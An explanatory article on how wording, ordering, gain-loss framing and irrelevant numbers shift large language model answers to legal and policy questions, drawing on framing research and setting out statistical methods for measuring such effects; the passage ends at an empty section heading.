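# How wording, framing and order change AI answers to legal and policy questions

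## Why the same facts should get the same legal or policy answer

Lawyers, judges and officials now ask legal and policy questions of large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The answers can change when someone rewords a question, reorders its parts, describes the same outcomes as losses instead of gains, or includes an irrelevant number, even though the facts and the law stay the same. Researchers in computer science, law and linguistics study these changes to find out how reliable the answers are.

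*Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, which a US federal appeals court decided in 2024, raised the question of whether a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline had been doing "landscaping", the work that his insurance covered. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) asked Ministral-8B, a small model from Mistral AI, whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping". The model's output classed the work as a form of landscaping. When they added "If not, what would you call it?" to the question, the output was that such work is "not typically considered" landscaping. If the case had depended on the model's answer, the first wording would have favoured the contractor and the second the insurer.

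The example proves little about models in general, because each answer is a single output from one small model and the researchers were looking for an addition that would reverse the result. They use the pair to show that such reversals can happen, and leave larger studies to measure how often they do.

### What people ask models to decide

The trampoline question is a request to interpret a term. US judges often give weight to the "ordinary meaning" of a legal text, which is how an ordinary speaker would understand it. Some judges and scholars hope that a model can report this meaning because it has learned from so much everyday writing. Users can also supply the facts and arguments of a case and ask which side should win, or ask what a court is likely to do. Researchers have had models decide whether to grant a defendant bail, and a court could similarly ask a model to propose a sentence.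 A policy official may ask which measure the evidence favours.

Several real uses are on record. Kevin Newsom, a judge on the court that decided *Snell*, consulted ChatGPT about "landscaping" while he was researching the case, as he recounted at a panel that Harvard Law School reported. Judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan have used chatbots to interpret law, according to Waldon and colleagues. In government, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has told a newspaper that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts, a remark that the non-profit organisation AlgorithmWatch discusses in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*

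### Why the answers are hard to check

The usual way to test a model is to compare its answers with known correct ones, but for many legal and policy questions nobody has these. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give two reasons. First, no one can observe some outcomes, such as whether a suspect jailed by a court would have offended again while free. Second, people disagree about what the right decision is, especially when fairness counts as well as accuracy. Asking lawyers to mark the answers doesn't solve the problem, because according to *Caveat Lector* (2024), each lawyer may answer differently and several of the answers may be legally viable.

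The difficulty is greatest in a hard case, a legal question on which competent experts disagree. Researchers often identify hard cases by a split decision on appeal. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, collected 500 decisions of the US federal Courts of Appeals in which two judges outvoted a third. They had a model condense each decision into three paragraphs of facts and, for each of the two parties, one paragraph of its best arguments. The condensed versions use invented names so that a tested model could not simply recall the published opinion.

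Three leading models of late 2024 agreed with the courts' decisions about as often as a coin flip would. GPT-4o agreed in 53.9 percent of its answers, Claude 3.5 in 52.9 percent and Gemini 1.5 in 46.4 percent. In each of these cases, an experienced judge had read the full record and sided with the losing party, and the "correct" answer would have changed if one judge in the majority had switched sides. The figures therefore shouldn't be read as ordinary error rates.

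### The logic of a consistency check

A consistency check compares a model's answers to related questions with each other, so the tester does not need to know the correct answers. Fluri and colleagues give a general form of the idea. Suppose that whenever some inputs x₁, x₂, … stand in a relation P, their correct answers must stand in a relation Q, whatever those answers are. A tester finds inputs that satisfy P, runs the model on them and checks whether its outputs satisfy Q. If they do not, at least one output is wrong.

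For rewording and reordering, P is "these two questions are equivalent" and Q is "these two answers are the same". If a contract question has one right answer, yes or no, and a model answers "yes" to one version and "no" to an equivalent one, then one of those answers is wrong. A tester can know this without knowing any contract law, but can't tell from this check which answer is wrong. The check also works only if P is true. If the two versions differ in a legally relevant way, both answers may be right. Even with the trampoline question, people could disagree about whether the added sentence changed the question.

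Other relations work the same way. For example, a worse criminal record should not make it easier for a defendant to get bail, all else being equal. Fluri and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, with the records of 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, the model denied bail to the original suspect but approved it for a version of the same person with a worse record. We can tell that something went wrong in those cases without knowing who deserved bail.

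Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one, because a model can be wrong in the same way every time. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, mostly small ones, on 138 short insurance scenarios. When asked a plain yes-or-no question, three of the models gave the same verdict in all 138. In 84 of the scenarios, most of the people who had judged them found the policyholder covered, so a model that always answered "covered" would match the human majority 61 percent of the time without using the facts. It would also pass any check that only swapped synonyms.

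Even for a capable model, consistent answers can differ from human judgments. Purushothama and colleagues cite a follow-up by Petersen and others that tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, in the mode where it reasons before answering. Its verdicts were fairly robust to changes in the question but did not track human judgments well. Agreement between different models is also weak evidence that their answers are correct. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's hard cases, the three models agreed with each other 70 to 79 percent of the time, far more often than any of them agreed with the courts. The condensed versions of the cases may have been slanted towards one party, or similar training may have given the models similar leanings.

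This argument is somewhat weaker in hard cases, because it assumes that a correct answer exists. A legal expert reviewed pairs of answers in which one of these models had reached opposite results on the same question. The expert found none of the analyses unsound; they weighed the competing interests differently. Such a conflict shows that something other than the facts and the law changed the result, though it does not prove a legal error. A party who lost for that reason has a fair complaint, even if a careful judge could have reached the same result. Whether every such change is a fault is a philosophical question.

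### Four changes to a question

Most of the research concerns four ways of changing a question while trying to keep the facts, the law and the task the same. An edit that keeps all three the same is a meaning-preserving change. The table applies each type of edit to an invented claim by a contractor against an insurer.

| Change | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Does the policy cover this claim?" | "Does this claim fall within the policy?" |
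| Reordering | The contractor's argument, then the insurer's | The insurer's argument, then the contractor's |
| Gain-loss framing | "The claim has a 60% chance of succeeding." | "The claim has a 40% chance of not succeeding." |
| Irrelevant number | A request for a damages figure, in a file numbered 14 | The same request, in a file numbered 9,400 |

When a model changes its answer because a question was reworded, researchers call this paraphrase sensitivity. The edits can be very small. Purushothama and colleagues changed "yes or no" to "no or yes" at the end of a question, and in other versions asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the policyholder was covered.

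An order effect is a change in the answer that results from the order in which the material is presented. Legal questions are open to order effects because one side's argument has to come first. For example, each of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's 500 questions gives one party's full case before the other's.

Gain-loss framing describes the same outcomes as either what a person keeps or what they lose. The two probabilities in the table describe the same prospect, so a client deciding whether to sue should get the same advice whichever one is used. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested seven models on 240 scenarios from medicine, finance, education and careers, and consumer law. The recommendation changed in 32.4 percent of the comparisons, mostly to or from "uncertain", and switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63 percent.

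A number with no bearing on the case, which psychologists call an anchor, can also shift a numerical answer towards it. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites a 2006 paper by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack on how irrelevant anchors influence the sentencing decisions of legal experts. Irrelevant words may have a similar effect. At the Harvard panel, Carissa Chen, a doctoral student in economics, described experiments in which a remark such as "Red is the best color in the world" influenced whether a model classed a tomato as a vegetable.

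How much wording, framing and order matter depends heavily on the model. According to *Speaking of Language* (2026), the most advanced systems are less sensitive to the form of a legal question than small ones, though they still give some implausible answers. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that answers were similar across model families, settings and versions of the prompt (the text a user gives a model), while people disagreed with one another much more. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), which repeated an experiment first run on human judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro almost always followed the applicable law.

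These results are a good reason not to apply findings about small or old models to current ones, but they do not show that newer models are consistent under every kind of change. GPT-5, which follows the law so regularly, still changed its category of advice in 33.4 percent of Zhang and colleagues' gain-loss comparisons, slightly more than the seven-model average.

### How a model produces an answer, and why it can vary

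A language model builds its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from Waldon and colleagues, a good model given the text "For a long time I went to bed" assigns a high probability to "early" and a very low one to "crackers". The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and it repeats this until the answer is complete.

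The probabilities depend on all the preceding text, including the exact words of the question, so two equivalent questions are not guaranteed to produce the same probabilities. Training may bring the probabilities close together, but only testing can show how close.

Sampling means picking a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours the most likely tokens. At temperature T, the program raises each token's temperature-1 probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the next token must be "yes" or "no", with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent at temperature 1. The chance of "yes" rises to 69 percent at temperature 0.5 and to 98 percent at 0.1. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most likely token.

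A low temperature makes answers more consistent, but it can also hide how close a decision was. If a new wording lowers the chance of "yes" from 52 to 48 percent, the answer at temperature 0 switches from "yes" to "no". At temperature 1, the same shift would be hard to notice without asking each version many times.

Commercial models have often given different answers to the same text even at temperature 0, a setting that should in principle make their answers identical. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme submitted each of their 500 hard cases 20 times, word for word, at that setting. Claude 3.5 did not always name the same winner in 10.6 percent of the cases, GPT-4o in 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4 percent.

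The companies publish too little for outsiders to be sure of the cause, but the two researchers suggest some likely ones. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A company may also spread requests over many machines, whose hardware rounds in slightly different ways. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can determine which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so two runs that first differ by a single word can end with different winners.

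This variation complicates any test of wording. In *Judge AI* (2026), a study in which GPT decides an appeal, the researchers tried several versions of their instructions and could not be certain whether the new content or chance had produced the different results. To separate the two, a tester also has to submit each version several times unchanged and count how often the answer differs.

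## When a new wording is a new question

Psychologists and economists argued about equivalent questions long before anyone put them to language models. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) states the principle of invariance, which holds that different ways of presenting the same choice should lead to the same preference. Two descriptions present the same choice if the person choosing would agree, on reflection, that they do. The person's preference should then be the same under both descriptions, even without that reflection.

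The consistency checks for rewording and reordering rest on the principle of invariance. Tversky and Kahneman ranked it highest among four principles behind the standard theory of decisions under risk. Other theorists had given up some of the other principles because of evidence that conflicted with the theory, but they all kept invariance.

### The disease problem

The best-known demonstration that people violate invariance comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

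| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, so the two sure options are the same. The two gambles are also the same, and each saves an average of 1/3 × 600 = 200 people, as many as the sure option. A person can reasonably choose either the sure option or the gamble, depending on their attitude to risk, but has no obvious reason to switch when the wording changes from "saved" to "die".

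Each student saw only one version, so none gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50 percent of the students (72 − 22) would have chosen the sure option under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life matters a little less to them than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a gain is the square root of the number of people saved. The sure option is then worth √200, or about 14.1, and the gamble is worth 1/3 × √600, or about 8.2. If the pain of a loss is likewise the square root of the number of deaths, it is √400, or 20, for the sure option and 2/3 × √600, or about 16.3, for the gamble. People would therefore prefer the sure option when the outcomes are described as lives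 saved, and the gamble when they are described as deaths. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.

These attitudes can leave people worse off by their own standards. In another of the 1981 problems, 150 people made two choices at once. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and most took a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular options give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The other two give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. But 73 percent chose the worse pair and 3 percent the better one. When 86 other people saw the combined odds and amounts, all chose the better pair.

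This is a good argument for invariance, because it assumes only that people prefer more money to less. Tversky and Kahneman were more cautious about the disease problem. They wrote that such reversals are not necessarily irrational, because looking for other ways to describe a problem takes effort. They also accepted that comparing the two versions does not make it obvious which preference someone should give up.

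### What a choice of words can reveal

Two statements are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued that logically equivalent descriptions can still deserve different responses, because people do not choose their words at random and a listener can learn something from the choice. To deserve the same response, the descriptions must also be information equivalent, which means that a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

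Sher and McKenzie use probability to make the argument in *Framing Effects and Rationality*. Let C be a background fact, and suppose a speaker is more likely to use wording A when C is true than when it is false. Then C is more probable if the speaker uses A than if the speaker uses the alternative, B. For example, suppose half of all new treatments are better than the usual one. Doctors quote the survival rate for 80 percent of the better treatments and 40 percent of the others, and otherwise quote the death rate. A patient who hears a survival rate should put the chance that the treatment is better at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67 percent. A patient who hears a death rate should put it at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25 percent. So even if the two figures are equivalent, the patients have good reason to feel differently about them.

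People do choose words in this way. Sher and McKenzie had participants roll a six-sided die six times and describe the result. Some dice had five white sides and one black side, and others had the reverse. When three of the six rolls came up black, 83 percent of participants described the result by the number of black rolls if the die had one black side, but only 36 percent did if it had five. Listeners pick up on the pattern. After pouring water from a full cup into an empty one, participants asked to hand over "a half-empty cup" were more likely to choose the one that had started full.

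This objection works well for descriptions of a single thing, such as a treatment or a product. It is much weaker for the disease problem, where both options use the same wording. If "saved" suggests something good, it does so for both the sure option and the gamble. Sher and McKenzie wrote that they did not know whether leaked information mattered in such problems. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (2025), McKenzie, Sher and colleagues still consider its relevance there not well established.

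The objection is also weaker in a courtroom. An insurer's lawyer has a reason to stress a claim's chance of failing whether that chance is large or small. If the lawyer would use the same wording either way, the judge can learn nothing from it about the claim's chances. A neutral expert's choice of words may be more informative, but a judge can usually ask what the expert meant.

When researchers test a language model with randomly assigned wordings, they break the usual link between a question's wording and the background facts, but the model cannot tell this from the question. Because it was trained on ordinary writing, it may respond to a pattern that holds in conversation but not in the test. That would explain why its answer changed, and the same change might be reasonable for a user who chose the words naturally.

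### The "at least" reading

Another objection is that the two sure options mean different things to readers. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, so a reader may take it to mean "at least 200", and may likewise take "400 people will die" to mean "at least 400". On that reading, the first option saves 200 or more and the second saves 200 or fewer, so it makes sense to prefer the first.

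Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, describes an earlier experiment in which he asked people how they had read the number. The problem was much like the original, with 600 people at risk in a war-torn region. Sixty-four percent read the number as "at least", 30 percent as "exactly" and 6 percent as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who read it as "at least". When Mandel spelled out what would happen to all 600 people, the share reading it as "at least" fell to 24 percent and the wording no longer affected the choice.

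Later results make this explanation look incomplete. In another of Mandel's experiments, 58 percent chose the sure option in the "saved" version and 26 percent in the "die" version. With "exactly" added, the figures were 59 and 43 percent. The gap was smaller, but with only about 38 people per group, the reduction could have been chance. In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" included.

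DeKay (2026) reports in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* that spelling out both halves of each option has usually removed the framing effect. An experiment that DeKay and a colleague published in 2024 was an exception, but only 97 people saw the complete descriptions. DeKay then ran a larger version, planned to include 480 people in that comparison, and the effect persisted. Ambiguity can probably produce framing effects, but such effects don't seem to require it.

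The "at least" reading may explain the choices, but Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, questions whether it makes them rational. If the writer meant exactly 200, a reader who took it to mean "at least 200" has misunderstood the question, even if they then chose sensibly. The original problem tells readers to treat the scientific estimates as exact. In legal drafting, though, a number can be ambiguous. "30 days' notice" normally sets a minimum, while "a payment of $30,000" normally does not.

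### When more than one answer is reasonable

Invariance assumes that a rational person has a definite ranking of the options. McKenzie and colleagues argue that people often don't have such a ranking and don't need one. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price in mind. If the hat is offered for $15, that person could reasonably buy it or not. Lowering the price to $14.90 wouldn't settle the choice, as it would if the person valued the hat at exactly $15. If one description of the hat leads to a purchase and another does not, neither choice is a mistake.

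Values can also conflict. McKenzie and colleagues borrow Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. In his 2020 book *Frame It Again*, which they summarise, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a rational person facing such a conflict should be able to look at it from each side. Describing the choice as a duty to one's country brings out different reasons from describing it as a duty to a parent. A choice that depends on the description may therefore reflect real reasons on both sides.

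Bermúdez applies this argument to self-control, fairness and cooperation, not to simple choices between a sure thing and a gamble. The argument also defends a person who has considered both descriptions. Someone who sees only the "saved" version and follows it has not weighed two perspectives, and neither has a model that receives only one version of a question.

Courts and public agencies, unlike shoppers, also need to treat like cases alike. Suppose a judge decides one claim for the tenant and an identical one for the landlord because the two files used different words. Even if neither claim has a single best answer, so that each decision is defensible on its own, the judge has treated two people differently without a good reason.

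### What may change a legal result

If invariance depends on what people would accept on reflection, it matters whether they do accept it. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) reported, without giving figures, that people who saw their own conflicting answers to the disease problem were typically puzzled and wanted to be consistent. Later evidence is mixed. In 1993 experiments by Frisch, cited by McKenzie and colleagues, 47 to 69 percent of the people who had shown the effect agreed afterwards that the two versions should be treated the same. In a study by McKenzie and colleagues, just over half of participants thought it would be in a patient's interest to be influenced by whether a doctor chose to say "80% cured" or "20% remain sick".

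Law depends less on this kind of reflection because legal rules determine much of what counts as the same question. The table sorts some common changes by whether they may properly affect the outcome.

| What changes | May the result change? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove a disputed fact | Yes | That side loses if the evidence is evenly balanced |
| The question presented to the court | Yes | "Was the ruling correct?" and "Was the ruling reasonable?" can have different answers |
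| The sentencing range in the statute | Yes | A lawful sentence has to fall within it |
| The sum claimed | Sometimes | It may cap the award, but does not prove the loss |
| A synonym with the same legal meaning | No | The facts and the rule are the same |
| The order of undisputed facts | No | The court has the same facts either way |
| The roll of a die | No | It has nothing to do with the case |

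The sum claimed is hard to classify because changing it only sometimes changes the correct award. Suppose the evidence shows a loss of $20,000, and the court cannot award more than the claimant asks for. A claim for $15,000 should produce an award of $15,000. Claims for $50,000 and $500,000 should both produce $20,000, unless the larger claim comes with evidence of a larger loss. If the $500,000 claim produces a higher award without that evidence, the sum claimed is acting as an anchor.

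Even the clear cases have exceptions. Reordering the facts can change them: "She signed the contract and read the terms" suggests a different sequence of events from "She read the terms and signed the contract". And words that are synonyms in ordinary speech may have different definitions in a statute.

### A test in three steps

These rules and objections suggest a way to judge a changed answer, once repeated runs have shown that the change is more than chance.

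1. **Compare the two versions.** Did the facts, the law, the task or the evidence about the facts change? If so, the versions ask different questions and the answers may properly differ. It still remains to ask whether the answer moved in the right direction and by a sensible amount.
2. **State any hint outright.** If one wording seems to imply something extra, write the implied information into both versions and ask again. If the difference disappears, the hint or an ambiguity probably caused it. If it remains, that hint cannot be the whole explanation.
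3. **Try to defend the difference in writing.** Could a judge or official give the change as a reason in a published decision? "The claimant did not meet the burden of proof" is a reason. "The lawyer wrote 'lose' instead of 'not keep'" is not.

An experiment that McKenzie and colleagues describe shows why the second step is useful. People rated a basketball player more highly when they read that he "made 40% of shots" than when they read that he "missed 60%". The effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball, and so presumably knew what a typical player achieves. These people showed the usual effect on a medical question, so they weren't immune to framing. Much of the basketball effect seems to have come from readers not knowing what a typical player achieves.

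The second step can mislead if the tester adds too much. Writing "200 people will be saved and 400 will not" removes the ambiguity in "200", but it also puts the good and bad outcomes side by side in both versions. If the effect then disappears, either change might be the cause. Adding only "exactly" is a cleaner test of the "at least" reading.

The third step covers the trampoline question, where adding "If not, what would you call it?" reversed a small model's answer. Whether or not the extra sentence changed the question, no judge could justify ruling that the work fell outside "landscaping" on the grounds that someone had asked for another name for it.

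### A collapsed roof and a training programme

Suppose a roof collapses after a storm. The owner's insurance covers storm damage, and the owner has to prove that the storm more likely than not caused the collapse. One competent engineer blames the wind and another blames rotten timber. A careful judge could put the probability that the storm was the cause at 49 percent or at 51. A tester asks a model three versions of the question:

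- "Has the owner proved that the storm caused the collapse?"
- "Has the insurer proved that the storm did not cause the collapse?"
- "Has the owner shown that the collapse resulted from the storm?"

The second version moves the burden of proof to the insurer, so it fails the first step as a rewording. A model could correctly answer "no" to both of the first two versions, even though the owner loses under the first and wins under the second. A tester who only counted matching answers would miss that the winner had changed, while one who only compared winners would wrongly report a fault.

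The first and third versions ask the same thing. If the owner loses under one and wins under the other, "proved" may have suggested a stricter standard than "shown". The tester can check this by adding the "more likely than not" standard to both versions. If the winner still changes, the difference is unjustified, even though a judge could defend either result on its own. A better answer to both versions would describe the case as very close, explain which piece of evidence decides it and reach the same conclusion each time.

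In the policy example, a city official asks whether to renew a job-training programme. One briefing states that 70 percent of participants find work within a year, and another states that 30 percent do not. The figures are equivalent, but an employee who has seen many such programmes might mention the failures because the others do better. If the two briefings produce different recommendations, the tester can add to both that similar programmes place 75 percent of participants at the same cost. If the recommendations then agree, the model had probably been guessing how the programme compared with others. The official could defend a refusal to renew by pointing to the better programmes, but not by pointing to the briefing's choice of percentage. Without the comparison, a sensible answer to either briefing would include a request for it.

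Suppose the city must choose between this programme and one that places fewer people in jobs but reaches those who have been out of work longest. Reasonable officials may disagree, because the choice depends on how much priority to give the worst off. If the official instructs the model to maximise the number of people in work, that is a new task and may properly change the recommendation. If two briefings differ only in whether they emphasise numbers or hardship, the task is the same. The model should set out both aims under either briefing and leave the choice to the official unless the city's policy settles it.

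## Measuring a wording effect against random variation

A tester has to know that the wording changed an answer before asking whether the change is justified. Suppose the tester gives a model 100 disputes between landlords and tenants, rewords each one without changing its meaning, and finds that the model names a different winner in 12 of them. The model might have changed about as many answers if the tester had asked the original questions twice, so the 12 changes alone don't show that the wording had an effect.

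### How often chance alone changes an answer

Let p be the probability that the model names the landlord as the winner of a particular dispute. Two independent runs disagree if one names the landlord and the other names the tenant. This can happen in two orders, each with probability p(1 − p), so the chance of disagreement is 2p(1 − p). It is about 2 percent when p is 0.99 and 50 percent when p is 0.5.

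Now suppose that 80 of the disputes are clear, with p = 0.99, and 20 are evenly balanced, with p = 0.5. Two identical runs will disagree in about 80 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.5 = 11.6 disputes on average, so chance alone can explain the tester's 12 changed results. A set of only hard cases would produce many more disagreements by chance, so its flip rate (the share of matched pairs on which the conclusion differs) can't be compared with the flip rate for routine cases.

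Researchers also count changed answers in different ways. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of texts 50 times per question, and used "flip rate" for the share of runs that went against the majority. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of models that read medical images, counts a question as flipped if any paraphrase changes the answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme call a model unstable on a case if even one of 20 identical runs names a different winner. The table shows how much the counting method affects the result when answers vary only by chance.

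| Chance of the more likely answer | Runs against the majority answer | Two runs disagree | At least one of 20 runs differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 18% |
| 95% | 5% | 10% | 64% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 88% |
| 70% | 30% | 42% | 99.9% |

GPT-4o was unstable in 43 percent of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's 500 hard cases, but two runs of the same case would disagree less often than that. Even if every unstable case had split 10 to 10, two of the 20 runs picked at random would have disagreed in about 23 percent of all the cases. The true figure is lower, because nearly all the runs agreed in a disproportionate number of the unstable cases. The same calculation gives upper limits of about 6 percent for Claude 3.5 and 27 percent for Gemini 1.5.

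A tester can't use these figures for another model. Only 24 cases were unstable for all three models, though that is more than the roughly 11.5 expected if instability were independent across the models. The temperature setting doesn't reliably predict instability either. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model whose temperature is fixed at 1, was unstable on 14 of 50 cases, a lower rate than GPT-4o's at temperature 0.

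### The measures and their formulas

Suppose a tester has a set of scenarios, each in an original and a reworded version. Let a and b be the model's answers to the two versions, and let a′ and b′ be its answers when the tester submits the same two texts again.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Flip rate | F = share of scenarios in which a ≠ b |
| Repeat baseline | R = ½ × (share in which a ≠ a′ + share in which b ≠ b′) |
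| Excess flip rate | E = F − R |
| Direct reversal rate | D = share in which one of a and b is "yes" and the other is "no" |
| Signed shift | S = average of s(b) − s(a), where s converts an answer to a number |
| Position bias | B = share of answers that favour the first-listed party, minus ½ |

For the signed shift, s might be −1 for "no", 0 for "uncertain" and 1 for "yes", or it might be an award in dollars. Shifts in opposite directions cancel out in S, so it measures consistent movement towards one answer, while F counts changes in any direction.

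To measure position bias, the tester runs every scenario in both orders, so each party comes first half the time. A model that decides purely on the merits then has a bias of 0, and one that always picks the first party has a bias of 0.5. A model that answers at random also scores about 0, so the tester needs a flip rate as well. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small models chose between two texts. Repeating the same order changed none of 100 verdicts, while swapping the texts changed between 19 and 47.

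The change in the probability of "yes" is a better guide to how a wording affects the people who ask than the excess flip rate, which is on average the square of that change. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability p to the original wording and q to the new one. On average, F is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) and R is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), so F − R is (p − q)². If the new wording lowers the chance of "yes" from 60 to 50 percent, ten fewer people in every hundred would get a "yes", but the excess flip rate would be only one percentage point.

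Repeating both versions also matters. Suppose the new wording raises the chance of "yes" from 60 to 90 percent. Answers to the two versions will differ 42 percent of the time, but two answers to the original will differ 48 percent of the time. If the tester repeated only the original, the excess would be −6 points, as if the wording had no effect. Repeating both gives a baseline of 33 percent and an excess of 9 points.

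### Twenty-five models and their own repeats

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) applied this kind of correction when testing 25 models as "judges", which here means models that grade texts, not ones that decide legal cases. The 880 items came from collections that people had already labelled. The models had to say whether a statement was true, rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, choose the more relevant of two passages, or choose the better of two responses.

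Each item came with two wordings of the same instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". Each model received both wordings twice, nearly always at temperature 0. The researchers had withdrawn an earlier version of the test, partly because one instruction meant as a paraphrase had reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no".

| Task | Average excess flip rate | Clearly above 2 points? |
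|---|---|---|
| Coherence rating | 18.1 points | Yes |
| Factual accuracy | 5.7 points | Yes |
| Better response | 4.5 points | No |
| More relevant passage | 3.4 points | No |

The researchers treated 2 points as the smallest effect of practical interest, though they chose that threshold after seeing the first model's results. The last column adjusts for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike. If the 25 models had counted as independent evidence, all four tasks would have passed.

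These averages leave out 11 results in which a model gave the same answer on exact repeats less than 90 percent of the time, because a noisy model can look insensitive to wording. On coherence, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same rating to 66.8 percent of items when the wording changed and to all items when the wording stayed the same, an excess flip rate of 33.2 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating to only 61.6 percent of items across wordings, but its excess was just 5.4 points because it gave the same rating to only 67.0 percent on exact repeats. DeepSeek's smaller excess doesn't make it the more reliable grader, so reports of an excess flip rate should always include the repeat baseline.

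The software around a model can have the same effect. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program instead of calling it directly, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8 to 68.4 percent. Its excess flip rate also fell, from 20.6 to 12.4 points, even though the model had become less consistent in every way. A lawyer who uses a model through a legal research product can't assume that results from direct calls apply to that product.

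### What a forced yes or no conceals

If the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", a model can become much less sure without changing its answer. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the probability of "yes" falling from 95 to 85 percent. At temperature 0 the model answers "yes" both times, so the flip rate does not count the change. If "uncertain" had been an option, a larger fall might have changed the answer to "uncertain".

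A forced choice has the opposite fault near the dividing line, where it makes a small difference look like a complete reversal. When Yagubyan's two models scored each text separately, the average scores for the paired texts differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. When the same models had to compare the texts directly, they still often picked a winner, and on 8 of the 29 questions more than a fifth of the runs gave a different answer from the majority.

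A tester can avoid both problems by allowing "uncertain" as an answer, asking for a probability as well, and reporting direct reversals separately. In the gain-loss comparisons by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, for example, most changes were to or from "uncertain". The overall flip rate still matters, because a client told "uncertain" instead of "yes" may decide differently, but it doesn't measure how often the model directly contradicted itself.

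An answer also has more ways to change when there are more options. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five coherence ratings into "high" and "low", the average excess fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Flip rates from tests with different answer options are therefore not directly comparable.

### Pairing and resampling

All of these measures compare two versions of the same scenario, which is called a paired design. If a tester used different cases for each wording, any difference in the answers might come from the cases. Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a 164-question programming test on which two models each score about 50 percent. If the models answer separate sets of questions, their scores must differ by about 11 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If they answer the same questions,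 8 points are enough, and averaging over repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4. The same arithmetic applies to two wordings given to one model.

When each case has several paraphrases, treating every result as independent can understate the margin of error. Suppose a tester makes 20 paraphrases of each of 30 cases and finds a flip rate of 20 percent in the 600 comparisons. If the 600 results were independent, the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true value, would be 1.6 points. But paraphrases of an evenly balanced case may all tend to flip, while those of a clear case never do. If each case's 20 results were always identical, the tester would have only 30 independent results, and the standard error would be 7.3 points.

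*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the usual remedy, which is to resample whole questions. A computer draws 30 questions at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers to each question together. It recalculates the flip rate, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

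Resampling cases does not make up for testing too few wordings. If every case uses the same two instructions, adding cases improves the estimate for that pair but gives little information about other instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated that standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small in two applications when they ignored the choice of wording and grading model. In the safety test he analysed, most of the missing uncertainty came from the choice of grading model. Wording made little difference on average, but its effect varied between grading models.

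### What a single repeat can show

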